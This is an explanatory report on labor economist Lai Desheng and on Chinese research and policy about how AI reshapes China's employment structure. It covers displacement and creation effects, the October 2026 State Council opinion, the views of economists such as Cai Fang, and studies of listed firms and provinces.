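# Lai Desheng on how artificial intelligence changes China's employment structure

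## Lai Desheng's work and the basic economics of AI and jobs

Lai Desheng (赖德胜) is a Chinese labor economist who studies employment, education and income distribution. Here he examines how artificial intelligence changes China's employment structure, which is how workers are spread across occupations, skill levels, sectors and regions, as distinct from total employment. This matters in China because the government wants firms to adopt AI quickly and also ranks employment among its main economic policy goals.

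### Lai's career and earlier research

Lai comes from Anyuan, in Jiangxi province. He took his first two degrees in economics at Beijing Normal University, began teaching there in 1991, and did his doctorate from 1994 to 1997 at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main social science research body. According to *LAI Desheng*, a detailed CV from Beijing Normal University, he became a full professor in 1999, director of the university's Center for Labor Market Research in 2003, and dean of its business school in 2008. In 2012 the Ministry of Education gave him the Changjiang Scholar title, a national award for professors, according to a shorter profile from the university. Neither page mentions a post at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains senior officials, but the CV has no entries after 2015.

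Many of Lai's early papers deal with segmentation, the division of a labor market into parts that workers cannot easily move between. He published on institutional segmentation in 1996 and on segmentation and graduate unemployment in 2001. In 2005, he and Tian Yongpo offered an explanation of China's "educated unemployment". During the same period, he also published a series of studies on how education affects income inequality.

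Employment quality became a regular theme of Lai's work around 2011. The term refers to what a job is like, including its pay, hours and security, rather than whether a person has one. In 2011 Lai and three co-authors published a measurement of employment quality across China's regions, and in 2013 he and Shi Danxi analysed questionnaire data on the subject. His 2015 paper with Ji Wenwen examined the allocation of human capital and its implications for innovation. Human capital means the knowledge and skills that people bring to work, and its allocation means how skilled people are distributed across occupations and industries. Both subjects are closely related to employment structure, though no title on the CV mentions AI.

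He also did policy research. His CV lists a 2009 project on a strategy for expanding employment for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and a 2011 evaluation of ten years of Chinese employment policy. The World Bank funded one of his projects, on a system to secure migrant workers' wages.

### How AI removes and adds jobs

Economists usually analyze AI's effect on jobs task by task. Yi and Zhou (2026), in *人工智能时代的中国人力资本研究*, describe a framework that splits production into tasks and classifies each by whether a machine takes it over, helps a person do it, or does neither. A job is a bundle of such tasks. For example, an accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers and explains odd items to the manager. Software may take over entering invoices long before it takes over explaining odd items.

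The displacement effect (替代效应) is the fall in demand for labor when machines or software take over tasks that people did. Firms gain by replacing staff with AI where it does the work more cheaply or efficiently. The creation effect (创造效应) is the opposing rise in demand for labor, which comes from new tasks and occupations and from output that grows as costs fall. Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo, whose paper Guo (2026) summarizes in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗*, identify three ways AI can add jobs. More efficient firms may want more workers, lower prices may bring in more customers, and AI may create new occupations.

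Employment equals output multiplied by the labor needed per unit of output, so the more labor AI saves, the more output must grow to keep employment level. If AI cuts labor per unit by 20%, output must rise by 25%, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A firm whose customers already buy all they want will not raise output that much by cutting prices, and any new jobs would then have to come from new products or tasks, or from other firms.

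The net effect is jobs created minus jobs displaced, over a stated period and area. The area matters because a firm may add staff by taking customers from a rival that then lays people off, so employment rises at the firm but may not change across the city. The period can matter as much. Cai Fang (2025) warns in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* that job creation may be smaller than job destruction and may also come later.

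Workers can lose tasks to AI without losing their jobs. Shen Wei (2026) points out in a newspaper commentary, *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能*, that they may move on to judgment and communication within the same post. Economists therefore distinguish AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with, from actual job losses. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究*, cite research in which more than half of occupations may have over 50% of their tasks exposed, with high-income occupations more exposed. Whether exposure leads to job losses depends on conditions that Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) review in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等*: whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces and which it strengthens, what skills workers have, how firms reorganize, and the surrounding institutions and markets.

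Routine work is manual or mental work that follows rules explicit enough to be programmed, such as repetitive assembly or standard bookkeeping. In the usual account of earlier computerization, much of this work was in the middle of the pay scale, while cleaning and care at the lower end and professional judgment at the upper end were harder to write down as rules. Under this account, the result was job polarization, in which the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks. In skill upgrading, by contrast, demand shifts away from all less skilled workers and towards more skilled ones.

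AI may affect more than routine work. Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, argue that AI differs from industrial robots and conventional automation because it can learn by itself. When they add this ability to the task model, it predicts worse unemployment and income polarization. Their result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring AI's effects from those of robots.

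### An invented firm

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees. Sixty do routine work at mid-level pay, 15 do high-paid technical work and 25 do low-paid service work. The firm adopts AI, which removes 20 routine jobs. Growth and new tasks then add 7 technical jobs and 8 service jobs.

| Group | Jobs before | Removed | Added | Jobs after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
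| Routine, middle-paid | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 42% |
| Technical, high-paid | 15 | 0 | 7 | 22 | 15% | 23% |
| Service, low-paid | 25 | 0 | 8 | 33 | 25% | 35% |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 15 | 95 | 100% | 100% |

The displacement effect is 20 jobs and the creation effect is 15, so the net effect is a loss of five jobs, or 5% of employment. The share of routine jobs falls much further, from 60% to 42%, while the shares at both ends of the pay scale rise, so the firm's employment has polarized.

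Total employment and its structure can change independently. If the firm had added 12 technical jobs instead of seven, employment would have stayed at 100, but the routine share would still have fallen to 40%. If the firm had not adopted AI but had lost a fifth of its orders and cut every group by a fifth, it would have 48 routine, 12 technical and 20 service workers. Total employment would have fallen by 20, but each group's share would have stayed the same.

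The same displacement, creation and net figures are compatible with different employment structures. If AI removes 15 routine and five service jobs, and all 15 new jobs are technical, the figures still match those in the table, with 20 jobs displaced, 15 created and a net loss of five. But the firm now has 45 routine, 30 technical and 20 service workers, and only the technical share has grown. This is skill upgrading, and a government that had prepared for polarization would be training people for the wrong jobs.

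Workers also fare worse than the net figure suggests. In the original case, if eight of the 20 displaced routine workers take the new service jobs and the firm hires its seven technical staff from outside, 12 people lose their jobs even though the firm shrinks by only five. The eight who stay earn less. Shen makes the same point about the whole economy, where employment can hold steady while some workers lose their jobs or earn less, because new jobs may appear in other regions and industries, at other times, and require other skills. If the firm cuts jobs in the first year and adds the new ones in the third, its employment drops to 80 before recovering to 95.

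The example shows one of several possible patterns. If AI displaces workers in the high-paid occupations exposed to it, employment in the technical row would shrink too, and the result would be neither polarization nor skill upgrading.

### The employment-first strategy

China's employment-first strategy (就业优先战略) developed with a focus on total employment. The State Council (2015), the country's cabinet, told officials to treat stable and growing employment as the lower bound of the acceptable range for the economy, and to use new urban jobs and the surveyed unemployment rate as important indicators for macroeconomic policy. Among public projects of otherwise equal merit, they were to prioritize those that created more and better jobs.

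The plan for 2026 to 2030 puts more emphasis on employment structure. Zou (2026), in *China to streamline its employment structure*, reported its release in June 2026. *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the supply of and demand for human resources as the main problem in employment. This is close to what economists call skills mismatch, where jobs stay vacant while people look for work because jobseekers don't have the skills employers want. Avoiding mass unemployment remains the minimum requirement. The plan also aims for services to absorb more workers, a higher urban share of employment, a better regional balance and the healthy development of flexible employment (灵活就业), which is work outside a standard full-time contract.

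This strategy has to coexist with a hard push for AI. In its "AI+" opinion of August 2025, the State Council (2025) set a target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, the State Council also called in the opinion for stronger assessment of AI's employment risks and for steering innovation towards uses with more potential to create jobs. In January 2026 the human resources ministry said it was drafting a document on AI and employment (Li Lei, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*).

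### The October 2026 opinion

The State Council General Office (2026) published the policy on 23 October 2026 as an opinion dated a week earlier and addressed to provincial governments and central ministries. Its 18 tasks are meant to promote employment-friendly development, a term from its title. The office accepts that AI will spread and tries to influence where it spreads first, how fast it spreads, and what happens to workers whose jobs are at risk.

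Several measures are meant to strengthen the creation effect. The opinion encourages eastern provinces to build core AI industries and steers related work, such as data labeling and smart device manufacturing, towards central and western provinces, so regional structure is an explicit aim. Eligible AI companies can get loans from a program for firms that keep or add jobs. Small firms are to get cheaper, simpler digital tools and fair access to data and algorithms. The government also wants to develop and issue standards for new occupations (新职业), which are those the human resources ministry adds to its official list. It wants to expand demand for AI trainers and digital managers, among other occupations.

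On displacement, the opinion gives priority to using AI in jobs where labor is scarce or the surroundings are dangerous. In labor-intensive industries, it asks for caution over the scope, intensity and pace of adoption. A press commentary by Yuan (2026), *创新谈丨AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法*, describes the policy as steering AI first towards work that is high-risk, repetitive or unattractive to people. But the official text does not include repetitive work among its priorities. The difference is large because workers doing repetitive tasks would be the easiest to displace.

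The most novel measure is the "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), which had never before appeared in a national policy document, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). Under it, a firm introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The opinion only encourages firms to explore such a system, and doesn't set the length of the period, the pay during it or a penalty for firms that don't offer one. In the invented firm, a buffer would do little to prevent the fall from 100 to 95 jobs, but it could help the 20 people who lose their jobs a good deal if it gave some of them time to train for the seven technical posts.

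The opinion's wording on risk assessment is firmer. If an AI project is subject to market-access review and could cause a large employment shock, reviewers must assess the employment risk at the same time, and the relevant departments must arrange support for workers who have to change jobs. For other AI projects, the opinion calls for assessments in light of actual conditions, which gives local officials a lot of discretion.

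Much of the rest of the opinion covers training and worker protection. Universities and vocational schools are to adjust their courses faster and add AI "micro-majors", and local training programs are to recruit young graduates, rural migrant workers and the unemployed. Eligible workers whom AI displaces are to receive career guidance, training and job referrals, and those with unemployment insurance are to get their benefits on time and in full. The opinion promises action against discrimination and fake recruitment arising from the abuse of algorithms. It also encourages flexible workers to join the urban employees' pension scheme and extends pilot injury insurance programs for people in new forms of employment, such as platform work.

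Some legal protection already existed. Chinese law lets employers end a contract, under certain conditions, because of a "material change in objective circumstances". Geopolitechs notes that Beijing's labor arbitration authority made clear through cases it published in 2025 that replacing a post with AI does not count as such a change.

In an interview for Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), Zhang Jie of Renmin University interprets the opinion as a guard against a large short-term shock to the labor market. The opinion contains no target for jobs saved or created and no budget of its own, and many of its verbs are "encourage", "guide" and "explore". Its provisions on measurement are more concrete. AI-related job losses now come under the existing mechanism for handling the risk of mass unemployment, and government departments are to share data on AI industries and employment. The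 State Council General Office also orders a dedicated survey to track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills changes.

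## Lai's account of jobs lost, created and changed

A search that left out most press coverage and most of Lai's coauthors found no text in which he sets out a view of AI and jobs, though he may well have published one. It is therefore unclear what he thinks about which tasks AI replaces, whether it polarizes demand for skills, how it affects migrant or older workers, and whether it will create more jobs than it removes.

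Lai's recent writing on employment in general shows how he explains labor market problems and what he wants the government to do about them. The account below relies on abstracts and opening pages, so he may say more in the full texts, including about AI.

Lai says little about technology in *增进劳动力市场发展的平衡性*, an article on balance in the labor market written after the Communist Party's 20th congress in 2022. He lists technological progress as one of five forces that have shaped China's labor market since the reform era began, along with institutional reform, population change, industrial upgrading and opening to the world. He focuses on the balance between separate labor markets, continuing his earlier work on segmentation. He argues that China grew fast partly because workers kept moving from the countryside to the towns, and from farming to industry and services. Now that higher education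 is widespread, he thinks the task is to place educated people where they can innovate. His argument concerns employment structure because the same number of workers can produce more if they are free to move.

Lai is more specific about young people. In *从战略高度统筹促进青年就业*, an undated article, he accepts that the number of young jobseekers creates some pressure but sees skills mismatch as the larger problem. He explains the mismatch using the economist Gary Becker's distinction between general human capital, such as language or arithmetic, which is useful in any job, and specific human capital, such as the ability to fly a plane, which is useful only in some. New entrants mostly have the general kind and employers want the specific kind, so Lai recommends vocational training tied closely to jobs. Schools can provide it through courses and internships, firms through apprenticeships, and outside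 training centers by helping people who are changing occupations. He wants the government to support all three in ways that give them more reason to improve quality.

The evidence behind this diagnosis is mostly Becker's theory. Lai also cites an average of 14 years' schooling among new workers, which shows that many are well educated but not that they have the wrong skills. Training also can't fill vacancies that don't exist, though Lai partly meets this objection by calling for economic growth to generate more jobs and for the market to match people to them better. A harder problem is that specific skills lose their value when the job they fit disappears. If AI changes jobs quickly, the retraining he proposes for people switching occupations may matter more than initial training. Lai also wrote about making education fit the labor market better in *增强人才培养的劳动力市场适应性* (2024).

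Lai and Wang Yan's 2024 study of green development, *“双碳”目标下绿色发展的就业效应*, is the closest of these texts to an estimate of how a large economic change affects jobs. Lai, by then at the Central Party School, and Wang used data on 30 Chinese provinces from 2007 to 2021. They found that greener development raised total employment, partly through industrial upgrading, and that the effect was stronger in eastern provinces and where services dominate the economy. They recommend green policies that differ by region and change over time, along with better training to reduce skills mismatch.

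They compare changes within each province, after removing lasting differences between provinces and shocks common to all of them. Something else, such as a local investment boom, could still have raised both green development and employment. They also measure total employment, so a province could lose many coal mining jobs and still show a gain. The result doesn't carry over to AI, which changes different tasks, and the data end before generative AI came into wide use.

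Lai's proposal most directly relevant to AI policy is employment impact assessment, which means checking how a policy or project is likely to affect jobs. In *健全就业影响评估机制的逻辑与路径*, Lai, Wang Qi and Peng Kan (2026) call better assessment an important tool for achieving high-quality full employment. One of the obstacles they identify is an ingrained habit of putting GDP first. That habit could weaken the State Council's October 2026 opinion, which leaves local officials to decide how closely to assess many AI projects. Officials whose superiors judge them on output have a reason to rate the risk to jobs as low.

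## How other Chinese economists see the balance of jobs

Several leading Chinese labor economists expect AI to remove jobs before it creates enough new ones. They disagree about whether the new jobs will catch up and what the government should do in the meantime. Lai's view of the net effect on jobs and its timing is unknown, so this section compares his views with theirs on the causes of employment problems and the remedies.

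### Losses first, gains later

In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Targeted policies can help cushion AI job impacts* (2026), Mo Rong, a member of China's national political advisory body, expects that AI will often replace jobs before it creates new ones, and that young people and white-collar workers will be hit hardest. This order is plausible because a firm can stop hiring junior analysts as soon as software does their work, while a new line of business has to find customers before it needs staff. The first losses may not show up as layoffs. Zhang Dandan of Peking University says employers are mainly cutting back on entry-level hiring, according to Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). Li and Wang point out that young staff learn judgment by checking facts and doing simple analysis, so a firm that automates those tasks may make its current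 juniors more productive and still hire fewer of them.

Mo proposes replacing workers gradually in some fields. Suppose the invented firm cuts 20 jobs at once and adds 15 at the start of the third year. It is 20 jobs short in each of the first two years and five short in each of the next two, a total shortfall of 50 job-years. If it cuts five jobs a year instead and still adds the 15 in the third year, the shortfall is 20 job-years. Employment ends at 95 either way, but gradual replacement gives workers more time to move. This gain disappears if the new jobs depend on savings from AI, because slower replacement would then delay them too.

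Mo and Lai agree that skills mismatch is a central problem for young jobseekers. Lai mainly proposes preparing workers for the jobs available, while Mo would also slow the loss of existing jobs where necessary.

Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo also expect AI to harm employment in the short run and benefit it in the long run. Displacement can begin as soon as a firm adopts the technology, but the three recovery effects they weigh against it all take time, because firms have to expand, customers have to respond to lower prices and new occupations have to emerge.

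Yang Liu and three coauthors reach a similar short-run result in *人工智能、劳动力市场摩擦与货币政策“稳就业”调控效应* (2025), using a model of the whole economy in which workers and firms take time to find each other. In their model, AI displaces labor sooner than it raises incomes, so employment falls at first. Cheap credit helps less than usual because firms use it to buy equipment instead of hiring. This complicates Lai's call for economic growth to generate more jobs, because growth that comes mainly from investment in AI may generate few of them.

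### Cai Fang's case for steering AI

Cai Fang, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the balance of jobs depends on how governments and firms direct the technology. In a 2025 article, he argues that AI will create jobs only if it raises productivity, higher productivity raises household incomes, and households turn the extra income into new demand. He thinks none of this happens automatically.

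Cai starts with why firms automate. According to the theory of induced innovation, they look for ways to save whatever is scarce and expensive. That fits China's recent past. Its population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128% between 2006 and 2021, against 57% worldwide. By 2023 China had 1.76 million industrial robots in operation, 41% of the world total. Cai worries that AI will keep replacing workers even where the labor shortage has eased, because it can raise productivity and cut costs enough to give firms a reason to automate anyway.

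He thinks firms have alternatives to cutting staff. Labor productivity is output divided by labor, so a firm can raise it by producing and selling more with the same staff, for instance by improving its products or service. AI can also serve aims other than productivity, such as education and elder care, which are compatible with creating jobs.

Cai doesn't expect firms to choose these uses on their own. In *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai (2026) explains that replacing a worker can bring an immediate market return, while creating a job often brings a social return only later. He wants public policy to pass on part of that social return in advance, to encourage innovations that create jobs. He thinks job creation could eventually outpace job destruction under the right policies.

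The 2025 article contains a more speculative proposal for changing firms' incentives. Cai argues that if the state provides more of what families need, wages have to cover less, so labor becomes cheaper and firms have less reason to replace it. He supports this with data from 118 countries and regions. In those with higher incomes, government spending makes up a larger share of the economy and household consumption a smaller share. But the comparison doesn't show that labor becomes cheaper. Rich countries often combine large public sectors with high wages, and if payroll taxes fund the services, hiring costs more.

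Even if total employment holds up, displaced workers may end up in very different jobs. Cai listed five destinations in a 2024 essay, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment*:

- more skilled jobs, which usually go to people other than those who lost the old ones;
- less productive and worse-paid work;
- services such as the performing arts, where demand is strong but productivity is hard to raise;
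- jobs serving new kinds of consumption;
- activities that society decides to recognize and pay for as employment, such as writing by unpublished authors.

Only the first clearly involves skill upgrading. If most people take the second route, employment recovers but its quality falls.

Cai also thinks the effects of AI will change as it improves. He describes two phases in the introduction to his recent book on employment, translated as *Cai Fang: theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026). In the first, AI removes jobs that need less human capital and adds jobs that need more, so the pace at which people learn skills limits the number of new jobs. In the second, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and tends to replace all jobs, so being more skilled than other workers no longer protects anyone. He believes the first phase is well under way and sees early signs of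 the second.

This prospect is why Cai proposed wider social protection in June 2026. He argues that it is becoming hard to know what people should study or which skills will keep their jobs safe, and therefore hard to decide in advance who should qualify for help. He would lower eligibility thresholds and use universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, as a reference for expanding existing programs. The minimum living allowance would reach more people and pay more, and the minimum wage would move towards a living wage. The pension scheme for urban and rural residents would become an unconditional basic pension for all older people, with no contributions required. Cai wants the expansion to be gradual. His article gives no estimate of its cost.

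Cai and Lai both treat training as essential and want the government to assess effects on employment, but they differ over how much training can achieve. Lai recommends teaching specific skills closely tied to jobs. Cai doubts that any particular set of skills will be enough, and so puts more weight on income protection.

### AI that learns the new tasks too

Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li are more pessimistic. Their starting point is a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which lines up tasks from the simplest, at N−1, to the most complex, at N. Machines can do tasks up to a boundary, I, and only people can do those between I and N. The wage is:

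W = (Y/L)(N − I)

Here Y is output and L is the supply of labor, so the wage equals output per worker multiplied by the share of tasks left to people. Automation moves I to the right, which leaves people with fewer tasks but raises output, because machines do the work more cheaply. New tasks move N to the right and give people more to do.

The original model assumes that people's advantage over machines grows as tasks become more complex. Machines cost less than people per unit of output at the boundary I, but more in the newest tasks. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, people keep moving into work they are better at, and demand for labor rises.

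Bai, Zhu and Luo drop this assumption because AI can teach itself. They expect AI to learn new tasks faster than people, and for less than it costs to train people, until machines are about as productive as people in both old and new tasks. Because machines are also cheaper to use, people then lose their advantage in new tasks, and AI soon takes over those tasks. Their example is checking whether ChatGPT wrote a paper. People set the first criteria for this task, and software then replaces them.

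A hypothetical example shows how much this change matters. Suppose people do half of all tasks and a worker costs twice as much as a machine. The two are equally productive at the boundary, but people are four times as productive in the newest tasks. Self-learning eliminates that advantage. The table gives the approximate change in wages when new tasks equal to 1% of the total appear.

| | Automation takes over 1% of tasks | Automation takes over 2% of tasks |
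|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | +1.4% | +0.1% |
| With self-learning | 0% | −1.3% |

Self-learning lowers wage growth by about 1.4 percentage points in both cases. If wages cannot fall, the authors argue, employment falls instead. They also expect a wider income gap, followed by weak demand, because displaced workers buy less and the machines that replace them are not consumers. Firms with unsold goods would then hire even fewer people and invest less in AI.

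The forecast depends on the assumption that machines catch up in every task. The authors also describe AI's marginal cost as close to zero because much of the data it learns from is free, but Cai notes that large models use a great deal of energy and money. Another objection comes from models that Li and Wang review, in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, those that still need people become relatively scarce and valuable, which supports labor's share of income. This effect is weaker in the model that Bai and his coauthors use, and even where it is strong, it lasts only while some tasks still need people.

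Their remedy is to shorten statutory working hours. If AI cuts the labor needed by 10%, a firm with 100 people on 40-hour weeks can keep 90 of them on the same hours or all 100 on 36 hours. Shorter hours would also give people time to retrain and to spend money.

Firms might respond by paying overtime instead of hiring. In the authors' cost comparison, hiring is cheaper when the fixed cost of employing another person, such as recruitment, training and social insurance, is less than the extra pay for having existing staff work that person's hours as overtime. With a 36-hour week, pay of 50 yuan an hour and overtime at time and a half, the extra pay is 900 yuan a week, so a firm would hire if the fixed cost per worker were lower than that. The authors therefore want strict overtime limits, higher overtime rates and cheaper hiring, with hours falling at different speeds in different industries.

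They also want hourly pay to rise so that workers don't lose income. Keeping weekly pay the same after a cut from 40 to 36 hours means raising hourly pay by 11%, which gives firms another reason to automate. They welcome this because they expect it to encourage innovation, but it could eliminate the jobs that shorter hours were meant to save. Their equation allows either outcome. They mention a planned four-day-week pilot in Spain and about 70 British companies that tried a four-day week without cutting pay. These examples suggest that the idea is practicable, but don't show that it raises employment.

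Bai, Zhu and Luo reject taxes on AI as the main answer because a country that acted alone would lose business to others. They see the same risk in raising hourly pay. They also doubt that governments can afford universal basic income, and fear it would weaken the incentive to work and let firms replace people faster. Cai is more open to basic income, though he uses it as a guide for improving existing programs.

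Bai and his coauthors differ more sharply from Lai. Lai wants to train people for jobs that employers are struggling to fill, while they expect a shortage of work, which training cannot solve. Training would still affect who gets the work that remains.

### Li Lixing's forecast and later review

Li Lixing and three coauthors estimated that AI could displace up to 278 million Chinese workers by 2049, according to Peking University's *Effect of AI on China's Labor Market* (2020). That total would include about 142 million workers in cities (32.7% of urban employment) and 135 million in the countryside (39.5% of rural employment). Women, older people and workers with little education or low incomes faced the greatest risk.

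This forecast estimated displacement without accounting for new jobs, and it predates ChatGPT. It was useful for showing how unequal the losses might be. Li and his coauthors recommended vocational training, as Lai does, but also suggested taxing AI equipment or robots to support workers or improve their skills.

In their 2026 review, Li and Wang Anqi give no comparable total and say the outcome depends on adoption, skills and institutions. They discuss a model by Hampole and colleagues in which a highly exposed occupation is less likely to shrink if AI's effect is concentrated in a few of its tasks.

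The effect on jobs and pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. In a model by David Autor and Neil Thompson, removing the simple parts of an expert's job leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay may rise while employment falls. Removing the expert parts opens the job to more people but may lower its pay. Li and Wang suggest that firms have more reason to replace people when they are free to reorganize jobs, while wage rules, unions or promotion systems may lead them to use AI as an aid.

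Jia Peng and Du Yang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *人工智能对劳动力市场的影响* (2024) that AI was unlikely to affect overall employment in China much in the short term, compared with the United States. Their reasons included China's mix of jobs and tasks and how far the technology had spread. They thought the long-term effects could be complex and far-reaching.

Li and Wang's approach fits well with Lai's proposal for employment impact assessment. Two firms with the same exposure to AI could make very different hiring decisions, so officials assessing an AI project would need to ask how the firm plans to reorganize its jobs and whether its staff can do the new work.

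## What Chinese data show about the points in dispute

Most Chinese data on AI and employment predate the wide use of generative AI, and few studies count both jobs lost and jobs created in the same place over the same period. The data still help settle some disagreements, particularly over which workers are exposed to AI and what happens to the rivals of firms that adopt it.

### Is routine work still the most exposed?

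Routine office work remains highly exposed to AI, but some non-routine office work is now exposed too. Zhang Dandan (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?*, ranked Chinese occupations by how much of their work large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do. Accounting, auditing, editing, sales engineering and programming were near the top, and cleaners, porters, restaurant chefs and dishwashers were at the bottom. Much programming and editing, unlike bookkeeping, doesn't follow explicit rules. Portering is repetitive, but a language model can't do it because the work is physical. Zhang concludes that these models affect mental labor more than physical labor. Her ranking leaves out robots, which may threaten porters more than language models do, and it measures exposure, not job losses.

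Census data show that employment was slowly shifting away from routine work well before these models existed. Pan Shan, Gai Qing'en and Hu Lianyi (2026), in *人工智能、职业技能结构与产业结构转型*, used three censuses and two large sample surveys from 1990 to 2015. They sorted the words in China's official job descriptions into routine, cognitive and social skills, so one occupation can count partly toward each. Over the 25 years, the routine share of employment fell by 4.25 percentage points and the social share rose by 5.04 points, while the cognitive share changed little. Most of the shift came after 2010, when robots were spreading but the government was also cutting excess capacity in steel, coal and cement, so technology explains only part of it.

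To look further ahead, the authors built a model in which each sector combines the three skills and AI raises the productivity of each by a different amount. If wages are equal and other technology is the same for every skill, the share of skill j in a sector's employment is:

xⱼ = αⱼM^(γⱼ(σ − 1)) / Σₖ αₖM^(γₖ(σ − 1))

Here αⱼ is the skill's share at the start, M is the level of AI, γⱼ is how strongly AI raises that skill's productivity, and σ is how easily one skill can replace another. The authors put σ at about 0.8. A value below 1 means a sector needs some of each skill, so when AI speeds up one of them, firms need fewer people for it and shift staff towards the others. For example, faster form-filling in a bank branch gives staff more time to talk to customers.

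In the main simulation, AI helps routine skills most (γ = 0.8), then cognitive skills (0.4), then social skills (0.2), and the level of AI grows by 30% a year. Between 2010 and 2039, the routine share of service employment falls from 40.2% to 21.9%. The cognitive share rises slightly, from 25.4% to 27.0%, and the social share rises from 34.4% to 51.1%.

In two further simulations, AI gets better at cognitive and social work over time. In both, the cognitive share rises and then falls. The table gives the changes for manufacturing and services together, in percentage points.

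| Simulation, 2010 to 2039 | Routine | Cognitive | Social |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's effects stay constant | −23.4 | +4.9 | +18.5 |
| Effect on cognitive skills rises to 0.8 | −20.8 | −0.6 | +21.4 |
| Effect on cognitive skills rises to 0.9 | −16.4 | −1.8 | +18.2 |

Routine work shrinks most in every simulation. Even when AI gets better at cognitive work, the cognitive share ends only slightly below its starting level. But the simulations use assumed rather than estimated γ values, and a mix of skills fitted to data from 2010 and 2015. If AI's effect on cognitive skills rises evenly in the two faster simulations, in 2026 it is still only 60% to 70% as strong as its effect on routine skills. By late 2026, however, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cognitive work could therefore shrink sooner and further than the simulations suggest,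 which would bring China closer to the second phase Cai describes.

Pan and colleagues also tested what training might do. With realistic pay gaps between skills, the cognitive share rises by 1.7 points over the period. If training makes cognitive skills so common that they no longer pay more than routine ones, the share rises by 8.7 points. This gives some support to Lai's emphasis on training, because firms use more of a skill when it becomes cheaper, although the workers who acquire it gain less.

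The assumption that AI affects social skills least is open to doubt. Zhang reports that employers' demand is falling fastest for communication skills and learning ability, and is also falling for emotional intelligence. Demand for professional expertise, management and collaboration is rising. Some of this may reflect employers replacing stock phrases such as "good communicator" with precise requirements in job ads. Zhang Dandan and Li Qiang (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, found that ads for jobs highly exposed to AI listed more specific tasks and skills after ChatGPT's release.

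### Does creation match displacement?

In the model, the number of workers is fixed and all of them have jobs, so it cannot be used to answer this question. Two studies of listed companies address it and reach opposite conclusions. Their data end in 2021 and 2020, so both are about earlier technology.

Peng Shuhong (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Application and Enterprise Employment*, found that firms using AI employed more people. He counted AI-related terms, such as "machine learning" and "smart factory", in the annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2021. The share of companies using such terms rose from 1% to 62%. He compared these counts with staff numbers, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes common to an industry or city in a given year. A 10% rise in AI terms was associated with about 0.66% more employees. For a company of about 2,100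 people, going from no mentions to one was associated with roughly 100 more employees.

Peng attributes 43% of the effect to productivity and the growth of firms' sales, and the rest to new tasks. Higher productivity alone had little net effect on employment. It reduced employment by an amount equal to 6% of the total effect because firms needed fewer people to produce the same output, but it added back 8% by helping them sell more. Most of the growth in sales came from other sources, such as better products. Peng found no significant change in employment in electricity, heat, gas and water supply, where lower prices bring in few extra sales.

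Word counts measure AI use only loosely, because a company may mention AI to impress investors. Ambitious managers may also expand a company and talk about AI at the same time. Peng tried to correct for this by predicting AI use from the government's choice of cities for a smart-city program. The estimated effect became about ten times larger, which suggests that firms in those cities were also growing for other reasons.

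Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that AI added jobs to the economy. Peng compares firms with others in the same industry and year, so he measures the gap in employment between adopters and their rivals, which is about 10% when adoption is a yes-or-no measure. Suppose two firms start with 1,000 employees each. If the adopter grows to 1,045 and its rival shrinks to 950, the gap is 10%, but the two firms together have lost five jobs.

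Peng found signs that rivals do shrink. When the share of adopters in an industry was 10 percentage points higher, companies that had not adopted AI employed about 2.8% fewer people. This estimate is weaker than his main one because it does not remove lasting differences between industries, so companies without AI may just be smaller in industries where AI is common. Some of the lost jobs may reappear elsewhere. A 10-point rise in the share of adopters in a city went with about 15% more employees at its AI producers, though the sample was small. If the rivals that lose customers are abroad, China gains jobs at their expense, and Peng found a larger effect among exporters.

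Yin Yanhui (2024), in *Facilitating or Inhibiting*, found that AI displaced more jobs than it created at 198 listed companies in Shandong, a large industrial province, between 2012 and 2020. He measured AI by the value of a company's machinery per employee. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, a 10% rise in this value was associated with about 2.7% fewer employees. The effect was somewhat stronger from 2016 onwards.

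This measure has a serious flaw because it divides machinery by the number of employees, which is also the outcome being studied. If a company with 1,000 workers loses orders and dismisses 100 of them, its machinery per employee rises by 11%. The data would then show more "AI" and fewer jobs, although the company had bought no new machinery. Yin also used the previous year's machinery per employee to predict the current figure, and again found job losses. That does little to solve the problem, because a company's staff numbers in one year are close to those in the next. Much of the machinery may also not involve AI.

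Provincial employment totals include both the firms that gain jobs and those that lose them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on China's Labor Market*, Santhadkitjakarn and Watanapongvanich used data on 31 provinces from 2006 to 2022. After controlling for lasting differences between provinces, they estimated that a 1% increase in AI patents was associated with 0.028% lower employment, or 0.018% lower when they allowed for delayed effects of economic growth and research spending. By the first estimate, doubling a province's AI patents would be associated with about 2% lower employment.

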